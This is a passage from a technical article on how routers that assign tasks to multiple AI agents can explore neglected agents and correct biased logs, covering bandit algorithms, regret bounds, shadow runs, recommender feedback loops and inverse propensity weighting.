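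Thompson sampling explores at random, and more often when there is little evidence. For each agent, the router draws a number from the Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate is given the agent's record. It then picks the agent with the highest draw. After the same unlucky start, B would get the next task with probability 1/6. If A had succeeded on 70 of 100 tasks and B on 3 of 5, a greedy router would choose A, but Thompson sampling would still give B about a quarter of the tasks.

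These rules treat all tasks as alike. LinUCB extends UCB to tasks with features, such as length or subject, which it represents as a list of numbers x. It assumes that an agent's expected result is a weighted sum of the features. The score is

score_i = θ_i · x + α × √(xᵀ V_i⁻¹ x)

Here θ_i holds the estimated weights for agent i, and α sets the strength of exploration. The matrix V_i summarises the tasks agent i has received. It starts as the identity matrix, and the system adds xxᵀ after each task.

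Suppose there are two features, one for slow queries and one for backups, and B has handled 100 slow queries and no backup questions. V_B then has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. With α at 1, B's bonus is 1/√101, or about 0.1, on a slow query and 1/√1, or 1, on a backup question. The router therefore tests B on backup questions, even though B has a long record on slow queries.

### The cost with two agents

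In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on the amount of exploration that any reliable rule needs. A reliable rule, roughly, is one that learns to favour the best agent whatever the success rates are. When T is large, such a rule has to give a weaker agent at least about

ln T / KL(p_i, p_best)

tasks, where

KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL measures how easily results distinguish an agent with success rate p from one with success rate q. For rates of 0.7 and 0.9, it is 0.154. Dividing ln 100,000, which is 11.5, by 0.154 gives about 75, the number of tasks out of 100,000 that the router has to give A. Each of these probes loses 0.2 good answers on average, so the total regret is about 15.

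The proportional router in the earlier urn example lost about 28,000 good answers before B caught up at 250,000 questions. The Lai and Robbins limit for the same number of questions is 81 probes of A and 16 lost answers.

The limit is higher when the agents are close in ability. The table keeps B at 90%.

| A's success rate | Probes of A in 100,000 tasks | Good answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11 | 7 |
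| 70% | 75 | 15 |
| 85% | 941 | 47 |

Thompson sampling approaches this limit in the long run. The UCB formula above has a much weaker guarantee, of at most about 2,300 probes of A when the success rates are 70% and 90%. These figures also assume a perfect quality gate and agents whose abilities do not change.

### The cost with many agents and kinds of task

If the system keeps a separate record for each kind of task, it has to test every weaker agent on every kind. The next table applies the same formula to 100,000 tasks, divided equally among the kinds. One agent succeeds 90% of the time on each kind and the others 70%.

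| Agents | Kinds of task | Tasks of each kind | Probes needed | Good answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100,000 | 75 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 100,000 | 670 | 135 |
| 10 | 20 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 220,000 | Not feasible |

In the last row, the formula gives more probes than there are tasks. It describes long runs and does not strictly apply to such short ones, but exploration could still use up all the tasks. With 50 agents and 1,000 tasks of each kind, this would happen once every agent had been given just 20 tasks of each kind.

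A router with shared features can learn faster, because a result on one kind of task then improves predictions about others. In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) give the usual upper bound on regret for methods of this type, with d features:

regret ≤ constant × √(d × K × T × ln(T/d))

Going from four agents to 100 multiplies this bound by five. Regret per task still falls over time, because total regret grows roughly with the square root of T. More features allow finer distinctions between tasks but also add weights to learn for each agent.

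### Telling a language model to explore

Many routers are themselves language models, so a developer might try asking for exploration in the prompt. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models explore on their own. A model repeatedly delegated arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one of which succeeded 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model could consult each peer's record and how many questions each had received.

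In 30 runs of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to choose one peer almost every time, sometimes the worse one. A UCB rule tried both and then mostly chose the better peer. Fifty rounds are too few to identify the better peer reliably, since even 25 trials of each would put it ahead only about 72% of the time. The language models' clearer failure was to stop collecting evidence after the first few rounds.

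In a second experiment, ten Qwen2.5-7B agents each held one passage of text, and only two passages contained evidence needed for the answer. Although the prompt asked the agents to balance exploration and exploitation when choosing whom to consult, they fixed on particular peers and had higher regret than agents that chose at random. In a mixed team working on science questions, GPT-5 consulted the much smaller Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions. A version of LinUCB with access to the same information spread its choices more widely and had lower regret.

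The arithmetic for deciding when to probe is simple enough for ordinary code, which applies the rule every time. Newer models may explore better than older ones, but this step doesn't need a model.

### FlyRoute's exploration rule

FlyRoute divides the work in this way. Its language model picks the agent that looks best, and a formula then selects up to two others to probe. It ranks them by

exploration score = U × R × [1 + w × (1 − R)]

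U is the uncertainty score described earlier, 1/(1 + √m) for an agent with m stored successes. R runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the question's wording matches the agent's stored successes. The term in brackets is the novelty weighting, with w set to 0.5. An agent qualifies for a probe if its score is at least 0.06.

For large m, U shrinks at about the same rate as the UCB bonus, but U counts only successes, whereas UCB counts all attempts. U also stays the same while an agent waits, so going a long time without work never gets the agent another trial.

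The 0.06 threshold does not limit the number of probes either. An agent with more than 245 successes can't reach it even with a perfect match, but when no agent qualifies, the system still probes the two with the highest scores. Li and colleagues consider a profile well explored once it has 10 successes, but their published routing procedure has no step that stops probing then. If probing continued throughout, the replay of 7,211 questions produced up to 14,422 extra answers.

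The most serious problem is still that R favours skills an agent has already shown. Suppose the router sends a backup question to another agent, leaving A and B to compete for one probe.

| Agent | Stored successes | U | Match with past successes (R) | Exploration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 630, some on backups | 0.038 | 0.9 | 0.036 |
| B | 90, none on backups | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.014 |

The probe goes to A, although the system already has evidence of A's work on backups and none of B's.

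The novelty weighting does not reverse this preference, because w is too small. The product R × [1 + w × (1 − R)] rises all the way to R = 1 unless w is greater than 1. With w at 0.5, a perfect match scores 1, a match of 0.5 scores 0.63 and a match of 0.1 scores 0.15. If w were 2, a match of 0.75 would score higher than a perfect one.

LinUCB, by contrast, gives an agent a larger bonus on tasks unlike those it has handled. Li and colleagues sensibly include R to avoid sending database questions to an agent for phone software. A router could avoid such mismatches without penalising untried skills by comparing the question with the agent's declared abilities instead of its past successes. It would then depend on developers' descriptions, which may be out of date, but only to decide which agents to try.

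### What exploration added to FlyRoute

Li and colleagues compared their rule with three alternatives, keeping the router, seed queries, question order and judge the same. The table shows routing accuracy on the 1,298 test questions.

| Exploration rule | After 500 questions | After 7,211 questions |
|---|---|---|
| FlyRoute's formula | 84.05% | 89.83% |
| Random broadcasting | 81.97% | 88.06% |
| ε-greedy, with ε at 0.3 | 81.90% | 88.52% |
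| No exploration | 81.05% | 88.52% |

After 500 questions, FlyRoute routed 39 more test questions correctly than the version without exploration. By the end, its lead had shrunk to 17, probably because, as Li and colleagues point out, the success stores had become large enough to guide the router without further probing. Random broadcasting ended with six fewer correctly routed questions than no exploration, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

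FlyRoute's lead over random broadcasting fell only slightly, from 27 questions to 23. This suggests that the choice of agents to probe matters, despite the formula's flaws. But the rules may also have collected different amounts of evidence, since FlyRoute can get three answers to each question and a standard ε-greedy rule gets one.

The experiment hardly tested whether the formula prevents starvation, in which an agent gets too little work to improve its record, because each question could go to up to three of the four agents (one chosen agent and two probes).

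### Bandit routers on public benchmarks

Several recent routers use standard bandit rules or variants of them. In experiments, the routers' starting information and model of the task often mattered at least as much as the exploration rule.

Bao and colleagues give the clearest comparison of exploration rules, in their tests of OrcaRouter. Scores on the benchmark combine accuracy and cost.

| Method | Score |
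|---|---|
| Always use one well-chosen model | 70.31 |
| LinUCB | 69.81 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 70.00 |
| LinUCB with some random choices | 70.71 |
| LinUCB after a minimum number of forced trials per model | 70.74 |
| LinUCB with prior testing of every model | 72.08 |

The four middle rows are the versions mentioned earlier that learned from scratch. Each had to learn 424 weights for each of ten models from 5,000 prompts, which is about 500 results per model if it divided the prompts evenly. Having so few results for so many weights may be why exploration helped them so little. The Thompson sampling version sent 72.8% of its requests to one model and in practice used only about two models.

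The last row is the version Bao and colleagues submitted to the public leaderboard. Before it learned from bandit feedback, they ran every model on a separate set of prompts and used the results to set its initial weights. It also had more training data than the others, so its better starting weights are not the only reason for the difference.

Wei and colleagues trained the router BaRP under partial feedback, with a bonus for keeping its random choices varied. It averaged 73.57% on familiar kinds of task, compared with 70.87% for the largest available model. In a further test that also took cost into account, BaRP's quality score was 0.743, against 0.656 for ε-greedy, 0.643 for linear Thompson sampling and 0.617 for LinUCB. However, Wei and colleagues attribute this gap to BaRP using a neural network while the other three used linear models, so the scores are weak evidence of how well each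 one explores.

BaRP also had an advantage over a live router, which normally gets one result per request. BaRP went through the same logged prompts 100 times and could draw a different model on each pass, so it could get results from several models for one prompt. After training, it stops exploring and always picks the model with the highest probability.

*Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies LinUCB to agents instead of bare models. A filter first ranks the agents by past success, recent reliability and how well their declared abilities match the task. LinUCB then chooses among the top three. The researchers tested combinations of these parts on 100 medical questions, with and without splitting each question into subtasks.

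| How the system chooses an agent | Correct without subtasks | Correct with subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52 | Not tested |
| Top agent from the filter | 74 | 77 |
| LinUCB alone | 73 | 79 |
| Filter, then LinUCB | 79 | 86 |

A fixed filter did about as well as LinUCB alone, and combining the two did better than either. With only 100 questions, differences of five or six could easily be due to chance. LinUCB had learned from earlier questions and did not change during the test.

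The filter keeps costs down in a large pool, and accuracy stayed fairly stable as the researchers increased the pool from five agents to 100. But it can also bring back the original loop. An agent with a poor early record may never reach the top three, and then no exploration bonus can help it. Guan and colleagues describe the cost as a sum:

total regret ≤ loss from filtering out the best agent + regret within the shortlist

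If the filter keeps excluding the same good agent, the loss from filtering grows with every task. An operator could reserve one place on the shortlist for a randomly chosen agent.

Their version of LinUCB can also shrink a neglected agent's exploration bonus when a busy agent has similar features, even though nobody has tried the neglected agent. This happens because it keeps one set of weights for all agents and describes each agent by features such as its match with the task, workload and reputation. OrcaRouter avoids this by keeping separate weights for each model.

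Sridhar and colleagues supplement the results of the chosen model with estimates for some of the others. They train a predictor on past data that covers every model, then use its predictions as "surrogate rewards" for m models that the router did not ask. The regret bound becomes

constant × [√(d × K × T × ln(T/d) / (m + 1)) + e × K × √(T / (m + 1))]

where e is the size of the predictor's random errors, and the bound leaves out some logarithmic factors. With four surrogates per task, the first term falls by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. If the predictor is poor, the second term can cancel out this gain.

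Their experiments show the danger of trusting the predictor too much. The table gives scores on two routing benchmarks, calculated as accuracy minus a small penalty for cost.

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 0.628 | 0.758 |
| Real and predicted results in one model | 0.635 | 0.723 |
| Separate models, with more weight on whichever does better | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| LinUCB with every model's real result | 0.684 | 0.796 |

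On SPROUT, mixing predicted and real results in one model was worse than ignoring the predictions. Keeping them separate closed 85% of the gap between ordinary LinUCB and full information on RouterBench, and 36% on SPROUT. The method needs earlier results from every candidate model, so it offers little help with a new agent. A predictor trained only on a biased routing log could also repeat the mistakes recorded in it.

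*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey, describes other sources of evidence for bandit routers. PILOT initializes LinUCB with human preferences between models' answers, so it has less to learn from live traffic. A design by Bae and colleagues infers dissatisfaction when a user repeats a question. It combines Thompson sampling with forced exploration that becomes rarer over time.

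### When greedy choice is enough

If a router's tasks vary enough, that natural variation may replace deliberate exploration. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proves that with two options and sufficient variety, a greedy rule's regret grows as slowly as that of the best algorithms. The proof assumes, as LinUCB does, that results depend on a weighted sum of features.

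For example, suppose a question's difficulty x ranges evenly from 0 to 1. The agents' true success rates are

A: 0.9 − 0.4x

B: 0.9 − 0.1x

B is at least as good as A on every question. The system has the right formula for A but underestimates B by 20 points, predicting a success rate of 0.7 − 0.1x at difficulty x. A greedy router will still send B every question with a difficulty above 2/3, because B's predicted rate is higher there. B then succeeds 20 points more often than predicted, so the system raises its estimate of B, including for easier questions, and soon sends B almost everything.

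If no question were harder than 0.6, B would never get work and the mistake would persist. It would also persist if the system kept separate records for easy and hard questions. Greedy choice is therefore safest when each agent looks best on at least some tasks and its results on those tasks carry over to others. Neither condition is guaranteed when many similar agents have written profiles.

Bastani and colleagues also propose Greedy-First, which begins with greedy choice and switches to exploration only if the data suggest this is failing. In their simulations, it explored less than Thompson sampling and UCB and performed better. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual requests. Its router adds an exploration bonus only when a separate predictor predicts that exploration will help, and otherwise makes a conservative choice.

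The main objection to exploration is that some users get worse answers for the benefit of others. Bastani and colleagues cite clinical trials as a case where this may be unethical. The loss can also be large if probes are assigned carelessly. Suppose the best of 50 agents succeeds on 90% of tasks and the others average 30%. Sending 10% of tasks to random agents would lose about 6,000 good answers per 100,000 tasks.

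The count also weights all failures equally, although a failed database repair may do far more harm than a clumsy explanation. An operator could limit probes to low-risk tasks, but would then learn less about how agents handle risky ones.

### Shadow runs

A shadow run collects evidence without giving the user a worse answer. The router sends the task to the agent it ranks highest, whose answer goes to the user. A second agent receives a copy of the task, and the quality gate scores its answer, but the user never sees it. FlyRoute's probes could work this way, since its judge scores every answer and only one has to reach the user.

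A few shadow runs can be enough to correct a large mistake. If B answers 45 of 50 shadow questions correctly, the 95% interval for its success rate is 79–96%, well above A's 70%. A system that receives 1,000 database questions a day could collect this evidence in one day by copying 5% of them to B, which would require 50 extra answers and 50 extra judgments.

Shadow runs also compare agents on the same tasks, so neither benefits from easier ones. This can reduce the data needed. If A fails every task that B fails, and some that B completes, estimating the gap between them takes about half as many tasks as it would with separate random samples.

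In Sridhar and colleagues' experiments, learning from every model's result instead of only the chosen model's raised LinUCB's score by 0.056 on RouterBench, 0.038 on SPROUT and 0.075 on a third benchmark. Doing this in practice requires running every model on every request, which the researchers call generally unrealistic. Shadow runs on only a sample of requests would take less computation, but the researchers did not measure how much of the gain this would preserve.

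Some tasks are unsuitable for shadow runs. An agent that sends emails or changes a live database can't safely repeat another agent's work unless it has an isolated copy. In a conversation, the user's next message responds to the answer they saw, so the shadow agent can get a fair test only on the first turn. Copying a task to an agent run by another company may also disclose private data.

Users never see the answers from shadow runs, so the scores depend entirely on the quality gate and carry over any bias in it. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning*, Zeng, Tang and Ding (2026) instead show users answers from two models and ask which they prefer, taking price into account. They limit these comparisons to a short initial period, because constant requests for feedback would make the service much less pleasant to use.

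## Correcting logs for unequal exposure: lessons from recommender systems

Exploration gathers new evidence about neglected agents. An operator can also correct the existing log by giving more weight to results the router was less likely to collect. Researchers have studied this correction for years in recommender systems, whose logs have much the same gaps as a router's. The correction requires the router to record the probability of each choice and to give every agent a probability above zero.

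### How far the comparison holds

A recommender learns from clicks on the items it chose to show, much as a router learns from the answers it chose to request. Castells and Jannach (2023) note in *Recommender Systems* that data on clicks and purchases usually contain either a positive entry or nothing, which is also true of a success store. A system that treats every blank as a dislike, even for items the user never saw, makes an error called exposure bias.

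Users can ignore a recommendation or find an item without the recommender's help. An agent answers whatever the router sends it and gets no other work, so all the evidence about the agent comes from tasks the router chose. What users see can also change their tastes, whereas an agent without a memory keeps the same abilities however much work it gets.

A click also depends on what else was on the screen. In one simulation by Çapan and colleagues, a good item appeared only beside a better one for the first 100 choices. Even the model that accounted for what the user had seen underrated the good item at first. A quality gate that scores each answer separately avoids this problem.

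A router's log is easier to correct than a recommender's in one respect, because the router can record exactly which agents it queried, while a recommender often has to estimate whether a user noticed an item.

### Simulations of the recommender loop

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes a simulation that is the closest match to a router with unchanging agents. Its 100 users had fixed tastes, and new items kept arriving. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on the users' true preferences.

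When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the level seen with ideal recommendations. When the recommenders retrained at every step on all earlier data, all four made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations did. The effect grew with each round of training, without making users better off. Users whose choices converged most tended to benefit least from the recommendations.

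Chaney and colleagues also warn that tests on logged data favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the log. An operator who compares new routers using an old routing log could introduce the same bias.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from a million real film ratings by 6,040 users. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, each time adding the films that simulated users accepted to the data. The recommended films became more popular on average and covered less of the catalogue. Women had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes shifted more than men's. But the simulated users chose films by list position, not taste, so nothing could counteract a poor recommendation, and the study is better evidence of how the loop works than of how strong it is.

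In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interests could change. At each of 5,000 steps, a recommender showed the user five of 100 items. The user's interest in an item then moved slightly, depending on whether the user had clicked on it. Every recommendation method except random selection soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest.

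The bandit rules UCB and Thompson sampling slowed this narrowing but did not prevent it. Narrowing was even faster under a recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests, so accurate predictions did not protect against it. For routing, these results apply mainly to agents that learn from practice, and even their success rates are bounded, whereas interest in this model grows without limit.

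*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the loop can be weak. The study simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records, and retrained eight recommenders every month. It also varied the adoption rate, the share of choices that users made from the recommender's list.

The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all the demand. For one recommender on the Amazon data, it was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. On the music data, adoption made little difference to concentration. In both cases, concentration grew more slowly over time and seemed to be levelling off.

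Individual users' choices also became less varied over time at every adoption rate, including zero, so recommendations cannot have been the only cause. But users of a router normally cannot choose another agent themselves, so a router corresponds to full adoption, where the effect on the shopping data was strongest.

Concentration can also be good. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, notes that a loop can bring a high-quality item to more users.

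### Weighting each success

Suppose again that A answered 900 of 1,000 database questions and B answered 100, with 630 and 90 successes. This time, the router chose at random, giving each question to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1. These probabilities are the agents' propensities. Dividing each count by its propensity gives

A: 630 / 0.9 = 700

B: 90 / 0.1 = 900

These are the successes we would expect if each agent had answered all 1,000 questions. Each of B's successes counts ten times because B had a one in ten chance of receiving each question.

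The method is called inverse propensity weighting. In general,

estimated p_i = (1/N) × sum over agent i's successes of 1/π

where N is the number of all tasks, including those that went to other agents, and π is agent i's propensity for the task in question. The estimate is right on average because each task adds 1/π with probability π × p_i, and the two πs cancel.

This reasoning applies to each task separately, whatever happened before it. The weights therefore also remove the bias that arises when early results affect how much work an agent gets, provided π is the probability the router used when it assigned the task.

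Weighting can even correct for differences in difficulty that nobody recorded. In the earlier example with simple and hard questions, A had a higher recorded success rate than B, 86% against 82%, although B was better at both kinds. Suppose the router had 500 questions of each kind and gave A nine in ten of the simple ones and B nine in ten of the hard ones.

| Agent and kind of question | Questions received | Successes | Propensity | Weighted successes |
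|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, simple | 450 | 405 | 0.9 | 450 |
| A, hard | 50 | 25 | 0.1 | 250 |
| B, simple | 50 | 50 | 0.1 | 500 |
| B, hard | 450 | 360 | 0.9 | 400 |

The weighted totals, 700 for A and 900 for B, are correct. The log does not need a difficulty column, because the propensities already reflect whatever information the router used about each question.

The correction needs the propensity for each question. Each agent received half the questions overall, so using the overall rate would mean dividing by 0.5, which gives 860 for A and 820 for B and leaves them in the wrong order.

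The size of an agent's success store is an even worse substitute for its exposure. If the system divided each agent's successes by that agent's share of all successes, every agent would get the same score. Recommender researchers face a similar problem when they infer an item's exposure from its popularity. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *DPR* that popularity is a misleading guide to exposure because each round of recommendations changes which items users see in the next.

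### What weighting does to the loop

Gupta and colleagues show how the correction changes a loop. In their example, a machine-learning researcher comes across 90% of the relevant papers in machine learning and 60% of those in physics, and would cite 80% of the papers they see in either field. In the citation record, the rates then appear to be 72% and 48%.

If a recommender retrains on such records, the ratio of machine learning's share to the other field's grows by a factor of 0.72/0.48, or 1.5, each round. If the shares start equal, machine learning has 98% of the recommendations after ten rounds. With a correct adjustment for exposure, the factor is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the shares stay equal.

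Shares still follow real differences in quality after the adjustment. With success rates of 70% and 90%, the same formula would raise B's share from 50% to about 93% in ten rounds, which is what an operator would want.

To test the correction, Gupta and colleagues simulated citations among 41,600 real papers. Without any adjustment for exposure, 67.2% of the predicted citations were correct. Three versions with weights scored between 82.2% and 83.3%. A model that estimated exposure but did not use the weights scored 81.0%, so estimating exposure accounted for most of the gain. In a smaller simulation with repeated training, the uncorrected recommender suggested a growing share of papers from the reader's own field, but that share stayed stable when weights were used.

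The propensities in these experiments were estimates, with an average error of 19%. Gupta and colleagues' analysis suggests that rough estimates can still help. If the true propensity is 0.1, any estimate between about 0.053 and 1 gives a less biased result than no correction, but if it is 0.9, the estimate has to be above about 0.82.

### Small, missing and unknown propensities

Weighted estimates are noisier for neglected agents. For an agent with a constant propensity π, the standard error, or typical size of the random error, is

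√[(p/π − p²) / N]

With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points for A and 9 points for B. If B's propensity were 0.01, its standard error would be 30 points, and its estimate would be almost useless.

Weights can't help when a propensity is zero. If the router always sends backup questions to A, B has no results to weight, so its success rate on them can't be estimated from the log. FlyRoute's published rule for choosing probes has no random element, so its log could contain many such gaps despite thousands of probes.

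Routers built on language models add another difficulty because they usually name an agent without giving its probability. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the chosen agent's propensity is 1 and every other agent's is 0, however close the decision was. If the model's answers vary, an operator could estimate the propensities by running it repeatedly on the same question. But an agent with a propensity of 5% would be missing from all 20 of 20 runs about 36% of the time.

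Adding the randomness afterwards is easier, using ordinary code that applies the ε-greedy rule to the model's choice. With two agents and ε at 0.2, the model's choice has a propensity of 0.9 and the other agent has a propensity of 0.1, as in the running example. The operator needs to log only the model's choice, the agent that received the task and these two probabilities.

With K agents, the propensities are 1 − ε + ε/K for the model's choice and ε/K for each of the others. With 50 agents and ε at 0.2, an agent the model did not choose has a propensity of 0.004, so each of its successes counts 250 times. To limit the weights in a large pool, the code can draw from a shortlist of plausible agents. The system should then treat the abilities of agents left off the list as unknown.

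### Reducing the noise

The simplest way to limit noise is clipping, which caps each weight at a maximum M:

weight = min(1/π, M)

If M is 5, B's 90 successes count as 450 instead of 900, while A's still count as 700. Clipping halves B's standard error but also halves its estimate, so the router would again prefer A. Clipping suits logs in which only a few tasks have tiny propensities, but it brings back much of the original bias when one agent has a low propensity on every task.

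Self-normalised weighting divides the weighted successes by the weighted attempts:

estimated p_i = (sum over successes of 1/π) / (sum over attempts of 1/π)

The self-normalised estimate corrects for chance variation in how many tasks an agent receives. Suppose B happened to get 120 questions instead of 100 and succeeded on 108. The plain weighted count would be an impossible 1,080 successes out of 1,000, but the self-normalised estimate would be 90%. The method requires a record of failures as well as successes, and it is not guaranteed to be right on average. When all the weights are equal, it is the ordinary success rate, with the bias that adaptive routing causes.

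A doubly robust estimate combines weighting with a prediction. Let m be the predicted chance that the agent will succeed on a task, and let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

estimated p_i = (1/N) × [sum over all tasks of m + sum over attempts of (y − m)/π]

Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 80% for B on every question, or 800 successes in 1,000. B's 90 successes each exceed the prediction by 0.2, and its 10 failures each fall short by 0.8, for a net difference of 18 − 8 = 10. Dividing by 0.1 gives 100, and adding this to 800 gives the correct 900.

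With enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the propensities are right. If both are wrong, the estimate may be wrong too. For example, if the log wrongly listed B's propensity as 0.2, a correct prediction of 90% would still give an estimate of 900, but an incorrect prediction of 80% would give 850.

The table compares the methods for B, whose true success rate is 90%.

| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error | Main drawback |
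|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 90% | 9.0 points | Large random errors |
| Weights capped at 5 | 45% | 4.5 points | Underrates neglected agents |
| Self-normalised weights | 90% | 3.0 points | Needs failures; can be biased under adaptive routing |
| Doubly robust, predicting 80% | 90% | 3.1 points | Needs failures and a prediction model |

### Routers that use these corrections

Tsiourvas and colleagues train their router with a doubly robust estimate, using propensities inferred from the log. In their experiments, ignoring the old router's selection bias made routing substantially worse.

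*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) warns that when propensities are inferred, errors in the estimate of the past decision rule can carry through to the final result and invalidate its confidence intervals. A router that records its own probabilities avoids this source of error.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) measured how quickly small propensities can make an estimate unreliable. Three agents each answered a school mathematics problem, a router picked one answer, and only that answer received a grade. The researchers wanted to train each agent according to its contribution, meaning how much the expected grade would change if the router could no longer choose that agent.

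They estimated these contributions with a doubly robust formula and compared the noise in the resulting training signal with the noise from giving every agent the same grade. The doubly robust signal was 1.9 times as noisy after 25 rounds of training and 15.4 times as noisy after 150. By then the router had become confident, so some propensities were very small. When they calculated the contributions from grades for all the answers, the signal was 0.26 times as noisy as the shared grade after 25 rounds and 0.48 times as noisy after 150.

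Removing part of the division by propensities reduced the noise to 0.66 and 0.80. This version still trains the agents in the right direction on average, but it is no longer an unbiased measure of what each agent contributes, so it would be a poor basis for a profile.

In a further test with nine agents, the router picked at random, so every propensity was 1/9. Agents trained on a doubly robust signal did better than those trained on the shared grade in 24 of 30 comparisons. This shows that the method can work well when no propensity is very small, although always picking at random would be a poor way to route.

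### Exploration in working recommenders

Rules that explore can still leave large gaps in exposure. Mansoury, Pechenizkiy and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Cascade Bandits*, tested three recommenders based on UCB for 10,000 steps with 100 users. On music data, the one with the widest coverage recommended 90% of the items to at least one user, but it showed the average user only 18% of them. When the recommender explored less with frequently shown items, that figure rose to 35%.

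An agent's overall routing share can hide the same kind of gap, so an operator should check the propensities for each kind of task.

Large services struggle to measure the value of exploration. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Yi Su and colleagues at Google describe experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. They note that ordinary tests, which turn exploration on for some users and off for others, often show no benefit or even a loss. One reason is that both groups choose from the same videos, so when exploration helps a new video find its audience, users in the comparison group benefit too.

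The researchers therefore divided both the videos and the users into separate groups. They found that exploration let more videos find an audience, and they linked this larger selection to a better long-term experience for users.

The same problem would affect a test of exploration in a router. If two versions of the router share one set of profiles, the exploring version's probes also improve the other version's choices. Each version needs its own success stores and descriptions, or the test will underestimate the benefit of exploration.

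### Weighting evidence before rewriting a profile

A system that stores numerical estimates can apply these formulas directly. A written description needs another step, because a language model reading a list of past successes can't reliably weight each one. The system can instead sample the examples with probability proportional to 1/π.

In the example with simple and hard questions, A has 405 successes on simple questions and 25 on hard ones. An ordinary random sample of 30 successes would contain about two hard questions. A weighted sample would contain about 11, close to the share that hard questions would make up of A's successes if A had answered every question. The model that rewrites the description would then have much better evidence that A can sometimes handle hard questions. The prompt should also give A's estimated success rate on each kind of question. That rate is only 50%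 for hard ones.

Weighted sampling could also help preserve rare skills. If the router had only a 2% chance of sending B each backup question, each of B's successes on those questions counts 50 times and is much more likely to reach the rewriting model. Nobody appears to have tested this on agent descriptions, but Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary experiment that weighting the data made recommendations more useful and users less alike.

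The system would have to apply the weights at every rewrite. De Pasquale and colleagues caution that a one-time correction may fail in a feedback loop, because the process that caused the imbalance continues. If a router used the weights for one rewrite of its profiles and then went back to raw counts, A's larger volume of work would gradually restore its advantage.

Weighting does not correct a lenient quality gate's errors, and it magnifies those involving neglected agents. A bad answer accepted at a propensity of 0.02 counts as 50 successes. A reviewer with time to check only a few entries before a rewrite should start with those with the largest weights.

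## New and changed agents, and how to test the profiles

Weighting a log by propensity corrects for which agents got the work, but not for changes in the agents since then. If a developer has replaced an agent's model, a large weight gives an outdated result more influence. Weighting also can't help with a new agent, which has no results to weight.

### Why declines show up sooner than improvements

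Suppose B succeeds on 90% of database questions and A on 70%, and the router has correctly learned to send B all 1,000 questions a day. If a bad prompt edit cuts B's success rate to 40%, daily failures rise from about 100 to about 600. If a better model instead raises A's rate to 98%, nothing in the log changes, because A answers no questions. Users then miss about 80 good answers a day as long as the router never tries A.

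Even visible failures may take a long time to change the router's choice. After ten days, B has about 9,000 successes from 10,000 questions. If B's rate then falls to 40%, its lifetime average stays above A's 70% for another 6,700 questions, and the router gets about 2,000 fewer good answers than if it had sent those questions to A.

A success store that only grows is even worse, because it doesn't record B's failures and keeps gaining 400 entries a day. FlyRoute's store only grows, and Li and colleagues leave the removal of outdated examples to future work. Its exploration rule also becomes less sensitive as agents accumulate successes. Agents with more than about 245 successes get probes only through the fallback rule, which picks the highest scores regardless of the threshold. The main text of the paper applies that rule only when no agent reaches the threshold, so a single newcomer above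 it would prevent every long-established agent from getting a probe on that question. The appendix applies the fallback when "too few" agents pass, which would be safer.

In a system that explores, the asymmetry can be reversed. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated three options over 10,000 tasks. One succeeded 50% of the time, another 30%, and the third 40% except between tasks 3,000 and 5,000, when it rose to 90%. A standard UCB rule detected the rise quickly, because the third option had few trials and therefore a large uncertainty bonus. After the fall, the rule took a very long time to return to the first option, because the third option by then had about 2,000 trials at 90%, and its average would have taken about 8,000 more tasks to fall to 50%.

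UCB will not always detect an improvement so quickly. Garivier and Moulines prove that a rule that rarely tries an option must sometimes miss a change for a long time. They compare a rule's regret when nothing changes with its average regret when a weaker option becomes the best for one stretch at a random time. Under mild conditions, the product of the two is at least proportional to the number of tasks, T, so halving the regret in the stable case doubles the minimum regret in the changing case. No rule can keep both below the order of √T.

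### Letting old results fade

Garivier and Moulines analyse two versions of UCB for changing options. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past result by a constant γ, slightly below 1, each time the system handles a task. For agent i,

N_i = sum over agent i's tasks of γ^age

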